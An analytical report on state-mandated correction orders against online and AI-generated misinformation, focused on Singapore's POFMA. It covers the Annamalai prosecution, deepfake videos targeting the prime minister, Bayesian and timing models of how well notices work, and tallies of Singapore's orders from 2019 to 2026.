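# State-Mandated Corrections of Synthetic Misinformation: Effects and Costs

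## What state-mandated corrections are and what synthetic media changes

A state-mandated correction is a notice that the law requires a speaker, publisher or platform to show, telling readers that a claim is false or where to find the official facts. The most used law of this kind is Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA). Other laws remove false content, punish the people who post it, or require labels on anything made with AI. Officials now have to apply such powers to synthetic misinformation, which is false or misleading text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. It is disputed whether compelled notices change what people believe and share, and how much harm they do by wrongly marking true statements false, reducing trust and preventing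 debate.

### One order, from post to prosecution

On 2 and 3 October 2024, Kokila Annamalai, a Singaporean campaigner against the death penalty, posted on Facebook and X about Azwan bin Bohari, who was on death row for a drug offence. Officials found two false claims in the posts. According to *Woman to Be Charged With an Offence Under the Protection From Online* (2026), a release from the POFMA Office, which administers the Act, the posts claimed that the government schedules and halts executions arbitrarily and without regard for due process, and that the law does not require prosecutors to prove their case against accused traffickers.

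A minister decides whether to act on such a finding. *MDDI's response to PQ on Criteria Used in Issuance of Correction Directions* (2024), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's reply to a parliamentary question, gives the two conditions. Someone must have communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and the minister must consider a correction to be in the public interest. The minister in whose domain the falsehood falls makes the assessment. In this case, the Minister for Home Affairs, whose ministry runs the prisons, was assessing criticism of that ministry.

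Both conditions are broad. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) defines a statement of fact as anything a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact, and it counts images and sound as statements. A statement is considered false if it is false or misleading, in whole or in part, alone or in context. The public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. The speaker need not have known that the statement was false.

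On 5 October the POFMA Office issued Annamalai a correction direction, which requires the person who made a statement to post a correction notice beside it, leaving the original up. The notice links to a government page with the official account. The Transformative Justice Collective, a group that had made the same claims, received a direction the same day and complied by 6 October.

Annamalai refused to comply. On 11 October, the minister instructed the POFMA Office to issue a targeted correction direction to Meta and X (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction*, 2024). Such a direction orders a platform to send the correction to all its users who accessed the falsehood. On 22 October, Annamalai published a statement titled "I Defy", maintaining that her post contained no false facts and that the order was an attempt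 to silence her. The ministry replied that she remained free to share her views, that readers could compare the two accounts, and that the government's own credibility would suffer if it had made baseless accusations (Mothership, *Activist who refused to comply with POFMA order prefers that her audience*, 2024).

Other people then reposted the group's original posts, ten times on Facebook and thirty times on Instagram, on 23 and 24 October. The ministry responded with new orders to Meta on 5 November (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Directions*, 2024). In April 2026 prosecutors charged Annamalai with failing to comply, an offence that carries a fine of up to S$20,000, up to twelve months in prison, or both. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and CIVICUS, called on Singapore to drop the charge before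 a pre-trial conference on 14 May, arguing that ministers have used the Act overwhelmingly against rights defenders and government critics.

She could have appealed but had not done so by the end of October 2024. A recipient first asks the same minister to vary or cancel the direction. If the minister refuses, the recipient may go to the High Court but must keep the notice up in the meantime. The court can set a direction aside on three grounds, none of which concerns the minister's opinion of the public interest: the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible.

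Some recipients comply under protest. In March 2026 The Online Citizen, a news site that often criticises the government, posted its correction notices together with a rebuttal. Its article had called a minister's parliamentary answers "careful, precise, and notably incomplete". According to the correction direction, the article claimed that the minister had deliberately chosen to give incomplete answers. The Online Citizen's *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) contends that officials turned an inference into an assertion and then corrected the assertion. The site has a stake in the dispute, and it had lost all three of its earlier court challenges, as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026) points out. Still, the dispute shows that a correction could be wrongful even when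 both sides agree on the underlying facts, because they may disagree about what a sentence asserts.

### What the laws compel

A correction law compels someone to publish a correction but leaves the disputed words in place. It is easily confused with a government denial, which is an official statement that a report is false. The denial may itself be true or false. Singh (2026) reported in *Secretaries told to check fake news in two hours* that in July 2026 India's central government asked its ministries to post rebuttals on their own accounts within two hours of a misleading post. That put a duty only on officials, whereas a Singaporean minister can make critics post the official version on their own pages at their own expense.

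An AI label marks content as made or altered by AI. It does not indicate whether the claim is true, so nobody has to decide that before applying it. In the European Union, publishers of deepfakes must apply the label themselves, and national regulators can investigate and fine those who do not. DuckDuckGoose's *Deepfake Regulation in 2026*, a blog post from a firm with a commercial interest in the subject, notes that the duty applies even if the publisher did not intend to deceive.

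Takedown orders go further by removing content or blocking access to it. In Brazil, the electoral court can order platforms to remove campaign deepfakes. Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, which is separate from POFMA, lets the government order online services to disable access to material that it reasonably suspects of furthering certain crimes. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Assessment of AI-generated Deepfake Political Videos* (2026) confirms that this power extends to deepfakes, as POFMA does.

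Criminal penalties fall on the speaker, and a judge decides whether they apply. They usually require some guilty state of mind. In India, the Madras High Court quashed a case against a man accused of spreading false information about a state minister. It held that such posts are not an offence without intent to cause alarm, though they may amount to defamation (reported in Sajeev, 2026, *False Social Media Posts Against Minister Not Offence Without Intent*).

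Correction directions are the mildest of these powers, but the government can enforce them with the harsher ones. When the news site MalaysiaNow rejected a correction direction of 15 November 2025, Singapore ordered internet providers two days later to block the whole site, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Directs IMDA To Block Access To MalaysiaNow For Non-compliance* (2025). The correction notices that readers see are therefore speech that publishers could refuse only by risking a block or prosecution.

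### What AI changes

Annamalai was one named person with an address and a handful of posts. By contrast, the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos* describes nearly 300 videos from more than 30 YouTube channels, which the broadcaster CNA analysed over three weeks. The videos used computer-generated Mandarin voices. Seven in ten attacked Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, many with invented stories that his leadership was under threat. The videos had drawn millions of views, though experts thought bots might account for some of them.

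Producing videos at this volume is cheap. *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn't* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, puts the price of a 20-minute AI video at as little as one or two US dollars, so 300 could cost as little as $300 to $600. It also found channels that used the same script word for word with different footage and presenters.

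Variants are a legal problem as well as a practical one. POFMA can oblige a speaker to attach the notice to every "substantially similar" statement, but an order to a platform covers only the specified material and, on platforms the government has designated, identical copies. A video with a new voice and a reworded script is not an identical copy, so officials would have to identify it separately. In Annamalai's case, the ministry already took nearly two weeks to answer forty reposts made by people. Correcting only some versions may also do harm through the implied truth effect, the tendency to trust unmarked content more because other content is marked false. The Act lets a minister avoid the matching problem by making a platform or broadcaster show a correction to everybody, but this also introduces the rumour to people who had not heard it.

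Officials must also decide whom to serve with an order. The Act lets them address one to someone abroad, as they did with MalaysiaNow, but a threat of prosecution does little to deter an anonymous channel owner who can open another channel. Blocking the location would mean blocking YouTube. That leaves the platform as the only party officials can reach, and it may act faster under its own rules. Google closed several of the accounts within 12 hours of a report, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026), and replacements soon appeared.

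The government issued no correction directions against these videos. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information gave two reasons in *MDDI's Response to PQ on POFMA Action On Allegedly AI-Generated YouTube Video* (2026): Singaporeans would see that the stories were made up, and YouTube had already removed most of the known videos. The Online Citizen objects that ministers described exactly this kind of coordinated campaign by fake accounts to Parliament when they argued for the law in 2019. That is a fair point about the law's purpose, but it doesn't show that a correction notice would have worked better than removal.

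The government's first reason is the weaker one. When the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked whether officials test such videos on vulnerable groups before calling them obvious fabrications, the ministry described its legal criteria and public education programmes but did not mention testing. Recognising a fake may also not be enough. NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* summarises computer scientist Anthony Tung's view of why people keep watching clips they half-suspect are synthetic as "detection does not equal rejection". An English-language correction may never reach the audience of a Mandarin video, as RSIS warns, or that audience may take it as evidence of suppression.

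Realistic footage adds a different difficulty, because people give a recording more weight as evidence than a stranger's assertion. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook user posted a 23-second video of wrecked buildings with the overlay "Live now - Haifa". Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) acknowledges that independent fact-checkers had found that what appears to be the same video was AI-generated, but Meta left it up. People watched it about 700,000 times, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Convincing fakes also make it easier for people to escape blame by calling real evidence fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. A government that can order corrections is unusually well placed to benefit in this way.

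### "Made with AI" and "false"

Content is often both synthetic and false, like the Haifa video, but it can be synthetic and accurate, or false without being synthetic, so a test for one property is not a reliable test for the other.

In April 2025 a TikTok account posted a video with an AI-generated portrait of Wong and a synthetic voice-over in Thai. Its caption announced that Singapore's parliament had been dissolved, opening the way to a general election. The video was played more than 70,000 times, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). Parliament had been dissolved, and the election followed on 3 May, so correcting the caption would have been wrong even though an AI label on the video would have been accurate.

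A genuine photograph of an old flood, posted with the words "this morning", is false under POFMA's definition, which covers the context of a statement. An AI label would not apply to it because no AI was used. The claims in Annamalai's posts belong in the same category if the ministry is right that they are false. Officials objected to what she wrote and never suggested that AI wrote it.

A label therefore describes how a file was made, which a detector or a record of the file's origin can sometimes settle. A correction is a claim about what happened in the world, and somebody has to have the authority to make it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the body that reviews Meta's content rulings, asked the company for better labelling, better detection tools and information about where media came from. These measures all concern how media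 is made, and they come from a platform's own rules, not from law. They would help a viewer judge whether a video was filmed or generated, but not whether a missile had hit Haifa.

### What counts as working

Studies of these powers measure six outcomes, and much of the disagreement about whether corrections work comes from people looking at different ones.

Belief is how true a person thinks a claim is, usually measured on a rating scale. A correction can lower that rating, but the falsehood may continue to shape people's judgement even after they accept the correction. This is called the continued influence effect. For example, a reader may accept that a minister took no bribe and still think the minister a little corrupt.

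Discernment is how much more people believe true items than false ones. Suppose readers rate their belief in true items at 60 out of 100 and in false items at 40, a gap of 20. A warning that lowers the rating for false items to 30 cuts belief in falsehoods by a quarter. But if it also lowers the rating for true items to 45, the gap shrinks to 15, so discernment falls even though readers have become more suspicious.

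Sharing is a person's decision to pass content on, though many experiments measure only the stated intention to do so. Reach is the number of people who see the content, which also depends on a platform's ranking system and how many copies are in circulation. View counts are a poor measure of reach when some views may come from bots. A takedown can reduce reach immediately without changing the beliefs of people who have already seen the post. Even if a correction persuades everyone who reads it, a dispute over the order can bring the original to new readers. The forty reposts in Annamalai's case came within two days of her public refusal, but the timing alone cannot prove that the order caused them.

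Corrections can raise or lower trust in government. The Ministry of Home Affairs argued that making baseless accusations would damage its own credibility, but this holds only if readers can find out that an accusation was baseless. Official notices are also most persuasive to people who already trust officials.

The last outcome is a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they fear legal or official consequences. Withheld speech leaves no posts to count. If sharing of false claims fell by a third after a new law, the law would look successful in a study that tracked only those claims, but the study would miss any accurate criticism that the same fear may have kept people from posting.

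A fall in belief is also a less reliable measure of success when the state chooses what to correct. Experimenters normally choose claims known to be false, so a fall in belief is a gain. A minister may be mistaken about a claim or have an interest in the answer. If a notice convinced every reader that a true statement was false, it would get the best possible score on this measure despite misinforming them all.

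## Models of when a correction can change belief and keep pace

A correction notice can fail because readers distrust the officials behind it, because it arrives after most people have seen the claim, or because the claim reappears in a version without a notice. The simple calculations below show how much each problem reduces a notice's effect. They use illustrative values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not measurements.

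### What a notice is worth to a reader

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It uses odds, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true has even odds, and one with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose officials issue correction notices for a share *a* of the false claims in circulation and a share *b* of the true ones. A reader who sees a notice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by *b*/*a*.

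Suppose officials correct 60% of false claims (a = 0.6) and wrongly correct 3% of true ones (b = 0.03). Then b/a is 0.05, and a correction lowers a reader's belief in a claim from 50% to about 5%. If officials also correct true claims that embarrass them, and b rises to 0.3, the same reader's belief falls only to 33%. Officials catch as many falsehoods as before, but readers can't tell an honest correction from an abusive one, so they discount both.

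The effect of a correction depends on the values of a and b that readers assume. If a reader thinks officials mostly deny things that are true, say with b at 0.6 and a at 0.3, a notice should raise their belief in the story from 50% to 67%. The correction then backfires even though the reader has reasoned correctly. Kagoya (1998) modelled rumour as a game between people with incomplete information to explain a related pattern, in which a refutation makes the story more imaginative and often adds a conspiracy to it.

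The starting belief also matters. When readers trust a critic and give the claim odds of 4 to 1, a correction will lower their belief to 17% if they think b is 0.03, but only to 67% if they think b is 0.3. Readers may also judge officials by topic. A ministry with an excellent record on bank scams may have a poor one on criticism of itself, and the record on criticism is the relevant one in a case like Annamalai's.

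Credibility also changes with each exposed error. *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, a survey experiment in China, found that a denial later proved false reduced belief in a similar denial. In the evolutionary game model in *How the emotion's type and intensity affect rumor spreading* (2020), a government that responds to a rumour with blind optimism loses credibility early and falls into the "Tacitus trap", where the public rejects whatever it says.

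### What readers infer when there is no notice

The same rule applies to a claim without a notice, except that the reader multiplies the odds by (1−b)/(1−a). With a at 0.6 and b at 0.03, this is about 2.4, which raises belief from 50% to 71%. This increase is the implied truth effect. The reader is not making a mistake, because an unmarked claim is more likely to be true when officials are this thorough.

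If officials check only a tenth as many claims, a falls to 0.06 and b to 0.003. A notice is as persuasive as before, because b/a is still 0.05, but for readers who know how few claims are checked, the absence of a notice raises belief only from 50% to 51.5%. Readers who still think officials catch 60% of falsehoods will go to 71% without good reason. Cheap AI-generated content makes this error more likely, since it adds falsehoods faster than officials can review them, and readers can't tell from the notices that the share checked has fallen.

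In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) derived the effect from a similar Bayesian model and then tested it. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, and one group saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while the perceived accuracy of those left untagged rose to 0.229. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

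The second experiment measured willingness to share and put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. People would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped. When some were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the rest, a clear overall reduction. But if this spillover onto unstamped headlines stayed as large when fewer were stamped, stamping less than about a third of the false headlines would increase the sharing of falsehoods. Bayes' rule implies that the spillover should shrink as fewer headlines are stamped, so the result depends on whether readers notice the change.

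Adding a "TRUE" stamp to verified headlines eliminated the effect, as the model predicted. Correction directions mark only alleged falsehoods, so a government that wanted to copy this remedy would also have to certify accurate statements, including those of its critics.

### Officials with an interest in the answer

A takedown can leave no trace, so citizens have to draw conclusions from the absence of news. *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2014) models a ruler who can pay to suppress bad news before citizens decide whether to revolt. Suppose a scandal occurs 20% of the time and the press always finds it. If the ruler hides every scandal, citizens learn nothing from the absence of news and still put the chance of a scandal at 20%. If he hides only half, they lower their estimate to 11% when they see no news.

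Shadmehr and Bernhardt prove that, when censorship is costly, a ruler gains by committing to censor slightly less than he otherwise would. This promise is hard to keep because, once a scandal breaks, he may do better by hiding it. *A dynamic model of censorship* (2024) finds that the power to censor hurts the audience and the good official, and can hurt even the bad official, who cannot credibly promise not to use it. An honest government may therefore benefit from courts or auditors that limit its powers, because they give readers a reason to believe that b is low. At the other extreme, *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* finds an equilibrium where propaganda is uninformative, which corresponds to b equal to a.

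Corrections from a biased source can still be useful. *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022) models a speaker who wants an audience to accept a proposal and a fact-checker who may have its own preference about the outcome. Checks take resources and sometimes fail. A partisan checker can serve the audience better than a neutral one because it may run checks that the neutral one would not think worthwhile. A checker hostile to the speaker does nothing when the audience would reject the proposal anyway. Singapore's government reasoned similarly when it left the AI-generated videos about Wong uncorrected.

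But Levkun's checker decides only which claims to check. When a check succeeds, its verdict is always right, so b is zero. A minister using POFMA also decides the verdict, and Levkun's result doesn't cover that power. In the model, the threat of a check also doesn't stop speakers with a bad proposal from making false claims unless checks never fail. And if checking has an intermediate cost, two checkers can do worse than one because each leaves work to the other. An official correction office might displace some independent fact-checking in this way.

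### How many people a late notice can reach

Suppose a post's views have a half-life of h hours, so half come in the first h hours, half of the remainder in the next h, and so on. If a notice arrives after T hours, a share 2^(−T/h) of the views is still to come. For example, if h is 6 and T is 24, only about 6% of the views remain.

A targeted correction direction also sends the notice to people who have already seen the post. If 40% of them see the notice, coverage rises from 6% to about 44%. If the notice reduces belief by 30% among the people it reaches, average belief across the whole audience falls by 13% at this delay, compared with 2% if earlier viewers are not notified.

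In *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020), the model would eliminate that benefit. It assumes that people form an opinion based on the first message they receive and never revise it, so a notice helps only those who haven't yet seen the rumour. The true effect is probably somewhere between no benefit and the full 30% cut.

Half-lives differ enormously between platforms. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. By the halving rule, a notice that appears a day after a post comes before 92% of its views on YouTube and almost none on Twitter. On a typical YouTube video, a notice that appears after two weeks would still come before a third of the views. The targeted direction in Annamalai's case came at least eight days after the posts,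 so on Facebook and X it would mostly have reached people who had already seen them.

The halving rule underestimates late views. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, measured a median half-life of 79.5 minutes. At that rate, only about four in a million views should come after the first day, but about a third of the tweets added more than 10% to their view counts between the first day and the third. Facebook posts by news outlets last longer. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, found that these posts got 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, which implies a half-life of about nine hours. When Facebook removed older posts nearly a week after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, it prevented less than 1% of the engagement the researchers predicted.

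Reposting makes late action more valuable, because each repost prevented also prevents its own reposts. Schneider and Rizoiu treat this like an epidemic. If each harmful post directly produces n more on average, with n below 1, one post leads to a chain of 1/(1−n) posts, or ten when n = 0.9. If moderators remove each post in that chain after 24 hours, they prevent only the last 6% of each post's direct reposts, but the chain still shrinks to 6.4 posts, a cut of 36%. For real Twitter discussions, they estimate that removal at 24 hours would cut harmful posts by 29% under the hashtag #climatescam and by 13% under #americafirst. Schneider and Rizoiu assume that moderators also catch every harmful follow-on post on the same schedule, which is the hardest part when AI can reword each one.

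A correction leaves the post up, so it prevents less. If the notice stops only 30% of later reposting, the ten posts in the example fall to 8.6. This effect may not depend on trust in the government, though. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections and fitted a model of sharing to the results. Fact-checking changed what people shared by making them think of their reputation and by adding friction, and hardly at all by changing how true they thought the content was. This result seriously challenges any model in which notices work only through belief.

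In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the removal of illegal content on a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal cut exposure by roughly 95% to 100% when the average delay was below nine hours, and by about 60% when it was one day. Beyond 46 days, removal did not reduce the amount in circulation. The one-day figure is far above the 6% in the halving example, probably in part because removal also stops reposts and because the delays in the simulation vary around their average. If an office's delays averaged 24 hours and varied in the same way, 27% of views in the halving example would come after its corrections, because it would answer some posts quickly.

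Official response times can also understate the delay, because people see a post before anyone reports it. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before platforms detect illegal content, since most platforms report acting within a day of being notified. Some harm takes only minutes. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon coincided with a brief market movement before official denials took hold, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

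Faster decisions may be less accurate, which would make corrections less credible. Suppose readers follow Bayes' rule and start at even odds. If b, the share of true claims that officials wrongly correct, is 0.03 and the delay is 24 hours, average belief in a false claim falls by 20 percentage points. Cutting the delay to six hours raises coverage from 44% to 70%. Belief then falls by 25 points if the rush increases b to 0.1, but by only 12 if it increases b to 0.3. The shorter delay reduces belief more only if b stays below about 0.17, and counting the harm from wrongly correcting more true claims would lower that threshold.

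### When one claim has many versions

Suppose officials can issue ten orders a day and a producer publishes 100 versions of one false claim each day, all with equal reach. If each order covers one version, officials cover at most 10%, and the backlog grows by 90 a day. Doubling the staff raises coverage to 20%, but the producer can bring it back to 10% by publishing another 100 versions a day, which would cost $100 to $200 at the RSIS price of one or two dollars per video.

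With matching, officials need to judge the claim only once. If software recognises a share m of the versions, officials have to handle only the rest by hand. When m is 0.52, software covers 52 of the 100 versions and officials cover another 10. When m is 0.9, together they cover all 100. If the producer increases output to 1,000 a day, m has to reach 0.99 for officials to keep up.

POFMA's identical-copy rule for platforms gives a low m against reworded versions. Looser text matching helps somewhat, but in *That is a Known Lie* (2020), simple text matching could not easily link 48 of 100 sampled claims to the fact-checks that covered them. For pictures, *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020) grouped altered copies from WhatsApp in India with perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar codes even after cropping. This method would probably miss a newly generated image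 that makes the same claim. Language models can compare meaning, and *FACT-GPT* (Choi and Ferrara, 2024) uses them to link new posts to claims that fact-checkers have already judged. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021) extended matching to Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. Matching beyond English would also matter for any claim that moves between Mandarin and English.

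Even a low rate of wrong matches can make most notices wrong. If software scans a million posts a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it produces 100 wrong notices. If m is 0.9 and there are 100 real versions of the claim, it produces only 90 right ones. The wrong notices might land on satire or on news reports rebutting the claim. A correct notice can also become wrong when the facts change. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong today and correct next week.

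Matching can't help with a claim that nobody has judged yet, so officials must also choose what to check first. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much quick screening can help. If officials skim K items and check B of them carefully, the share of checks that prove useful is at most about p + 0.59√(JK/B), where p is the share of all items worth checking and J is the information, in bits, that a skim gives about whether an item is worth checking. Suppose officials can check 100 of 10,000 items and 1% are worth checking. Choosing at random yields one useful check on average. Even a poor skim, with J = 0.001, raises the limit to about 20 useful checks.

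That is encouraging, but skimming four times as many items only doubles the added benefit, and the analysis assumes that nobody designs items to fool the screen. The number of checks officials can complete also depends on what they are checking. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares language models by how much effort their misinformation takes to verify, including how checkable it is and how convincingly it imitates a legitimate source. A few fabrications that are hard to check could tie up an office as much as many crude ones.

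### The quantities that evidence must supply

A count of correction orders is not enough to estimate a or b. Estimating a also requires a sample of the false claims that officials did not correct. Estimating b requires the number of true claims in circulation and a reviewer independent of the minister to judge the corrected claims. The share of corrections that an independent reviewer would overturn is easier to find and almost as useful. If that share is 5%, a reader who knows only that a claim received a notice should give the claim a 5% chance of being true. Readers' reactions depend on what they think the share is, so surveys must measure that as well.

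To model timing, researchers need the average and distribution of delays from a claim's first appearance to its correction, and the proportion of earlier viewers who see the correction. Experiments have to measure how much corrections change belief and sharing, for both true and false claims, and how long the change lasts. To model volume, researchers lack data on how many versions of each claim circulate, how views are divided among them, and how often matching software misses a version or flags the wrong post.

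None of these symbols represents how speakers respond. According to ProMarket's summary, Federico Vaccari's research finds that interventions against misinformation can look ineffective or counterproductive and still leave citizens better off. A chilling effect could do the reverse, making corrections look effective while leaving citizens worse off, so evidence on corrections has to include how much false and lawful speech they deter.

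## Singapore's record of correction orders, 2019 to 2026

Singapore's government keeps a public count of its POFMA orders, The Straits Times has tabulated those from the first five years, and rights groups have followed individual cases. These records show how often and how quickly ministers have used the Act, on which subjects and against whom, but they are much less useful for judging how often the ministers were right.

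### The powers and the count

A minister can order a correction only if a statement is false and the minister considers a correction to be in the public interest. The Act lists six kinds of public interest. Goh (2024), in *Five years of Pofma*, examined every order up to June 2024 for The Straits Times and found that ministers relied mostly on two: protecting public health, safety, tranquillity or finances, and preventing a loss of confidence in the government. The other four concern national security, relations with other countries, elections, and enmity between groups. During the 2020 election campaign, senior civil servants made the decisions instead of ministers.

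The table lists the Act's main powers. The numbers come from the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026), which records 92 cases since the law took effect in October 2019.

| Power | Who must act | What they must do | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who made the statement | Post a notice and leave the original up | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried it | Send a notice to every user who accessed it | 39 |
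| General correction direction | Designated platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecom firms | Show a notice to all their users or readers in Singapore | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | The person who made the statement | Stop publishing it in Singapore, which may mean deleting it | 0 |
| Disabling direction | The platform that carried it | Block it for users in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | Designated platforms | Shut out specified bots or inauthentic accounts | 0 |
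| Access blocking order | Internet providers | Block a site that carries falsehoods, for instance after its owner ignores a direction | 5 |
| Declaration of an online location | The owner of a site or page with at least three corrected falsehoods in six months | Display a warning and stop earning money from it | 10 notices, covering 27 locations |
| Access disabling order | Platforms | Block a declared location whose owner breaks those rules | 3 |

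The three correction powers account for 190 orders, about two per case, because one case can lead to several. For example, the posts by Annamalai and the Transformative Justice Collective led to orders to her, to the group, to Meta and X, and later to Meta again. TikTok also had to notify users who had seen the group's video, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Activist group issued Pofma order over false claims on legal steps*. The official figures are counts of orders, not falsehoods, and don't show how many people saw a notice. They still include three orders that officials cancelled in September 2023 and a block they lifted in June 2026.

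Officials have never used POFMA's direct takedown powers, which the POFMA Office's page *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* describes as tools for more serious cases. But they have blocked whole sites under POFMA and individual posts under a different law, as the June 2026 case below shows. Parliament created the power to restrict accounts to deal with bots and coordinated fake accounts, but officials have not used it, even against the channels behind the AI-generated videos about Prime Minister Wong.

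Ministers have issued targeted correction directions, which go to platforms, more often in recent years. By June 2024, Goh had counted 113 correction directions and 20 targeted ones, or 18 targeted directions for every 100 ordinary ones. Subtracting those counts from the official totals two years later gives 33 more correction directions and 19 more targeted ones, or 58 per 100. Perhaps more recipients are refusing to comply, or perhaps officials now go to platforms without waiting to see whether recipients comply. The comparison is rough because the two tallies seem to follow slightly different rules. Goh lists four disabling orders by 2024, but the official count shows three in 2026.

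### From a letter to a block

Officials sometimes first seek corrections without using the Act. In October 2021 the Ministry of Home Affairs wrote to eight people and a Facebook page about posts that it said misrepresented what the minister, K. Shanmugam, had told Parliament. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts. The ninth, the activist Jolovan Wham, received a correction direction. The official count therefore includes only one order from a case in which the ministry made nine demands, and nobody publishes a count of the letters.

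Goh reports that when a recipient ignores a correction direction, officials typically issue a targeted direction to the platform about a day later. If the recipient is a website, officials may order internet providers to block it. Every platform that received an order in the first five years complied, although Facebook called a 2020 order to block a page disproportionate.

Refusing to comply with a correction order is a crime unless the recipient has a reasonable excuse (Kok, 2024, *Anti-death penalty activist faces Pofma Office probe for defying correction order*). The Act sets the maximum fine at S$20,000 for an individual, such as the activist Annamalai, S$500,000 for an organisation that refuses to correct its own statement, and S$1 million for a platform.

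The first correction can come quickly, as in April 2020, when the government responded on the same day to a Facebook page's claim that it was hiding COVID-19 cases. The most common delay in Goh's data was one day, but the average was 6.25 days, and one direction about a blog post on vaccines took 40. Facebook was involved in 110 of the 163 orders, far more than any other platform. If engagement there halves every nine hours, as the study of news outlets' posts implied, about 16% of it is still to come after one day and practically none after six. An order issued after the average delay would then have most of its effect, if any, on people who had already seen the post. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told Goh that the average delay was hard to reconcile with the government's original promise of speed.

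### Subjects and targets

The POFMA Office classes 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and the first quarter of 2023 as related to COVID-19. The other 54 of the 92 cases on record fall outside that period, so the pandemic accounts for a much smaller share of the whole record.

Goh's data count each order separately, so a case with many recipients carries more weight. Of the 163 orders, 44 concerned COVID-19. Another 11 concerned the Ridout Road affair, a 2023 controversy over two ministers' rental of state-owned bungalows, and 10 concerned claims about a population of 10 million, which came up in the 2020 election. The Health ministry was responsible for 23 orders and the Home Affairs ministry for 22.

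A count by target looks different from a count by subject. Three recipients account for 60 of the 163 orders, more than a third:

- Alex Tan Zhi Xiang, who ran the States Times Review and several other Facebook pages, received 27.
- The Online Citizen and Gutzy Asia, the site its team moved to, received 21.
- Kenneth Jeyaretnam, leader of the opposition Reform Party, received 12.

Others in the opposition also received orders. Leong Mun Wai took down his post and resigned as secretary-general of the Progress Singapore Party in February 2024, saying he took responsibility for the order. The Singapore Democratic Party complied with its orders, said publicly that it disagreed, and went to court. Officials issued 20 correction directions between the start of the 2020 election and polling day.

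Foreign publishers also receive orders, including MalaysiaNow and East Asia Forum, an Australian site that carried an article by an academic at the National University of Singapore. According to CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026), officials also corrected the activist Han Hui Hui in March 2026 for claiming in a livestream that she was not allowed to see her children in hospital.

The large COVID-19 share is compatible with the rights groups' charge that ministers mainly target critics, because a claim that the government is hiding infections is both a health rumour and criticism of the government. Carol Soon of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore research institute, told Goh that false statements appear in many places online but that officials generally act against prominent politicians and activists. She took this as a sign that the government recognises their influence.

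That explanation is plausible, and so is a more partisan one. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to find false claims by government supporters that had similar reach and count how many drew an order. Neither the official count nor Goh's dataset includes claims that ministers did not act on.

### Challenges and what they reveal about error

Few recipients have asked a minister to cancel or change an order, which they must do before appealing to the High Court. Goh's follow-up article, *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* (2024), reports that ministers had received 17 applications by June 2024. They granted all three that asked for changes on technical grounds and one of the 14 that asked for cancellation.

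The successful challenge was East Asia Forum's. The minister cancelled its direction only after the academic had asked for the article to be removed from all relevant sites and had apologised publicly, so the cancellation was hardly an admission that the correction had been wrong.

Eight of the 13 unsuccessful applicants appealed to the High Court. Judges dismissed six appeals in full and one appellant withdrew. The Singapore Democratic Party won its appeal in part, and officials then issued a new direction. The party later tried to vary a June 2024 direction about the prosecution of three women, but the minister refused in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*, a tracker of technology regulation.

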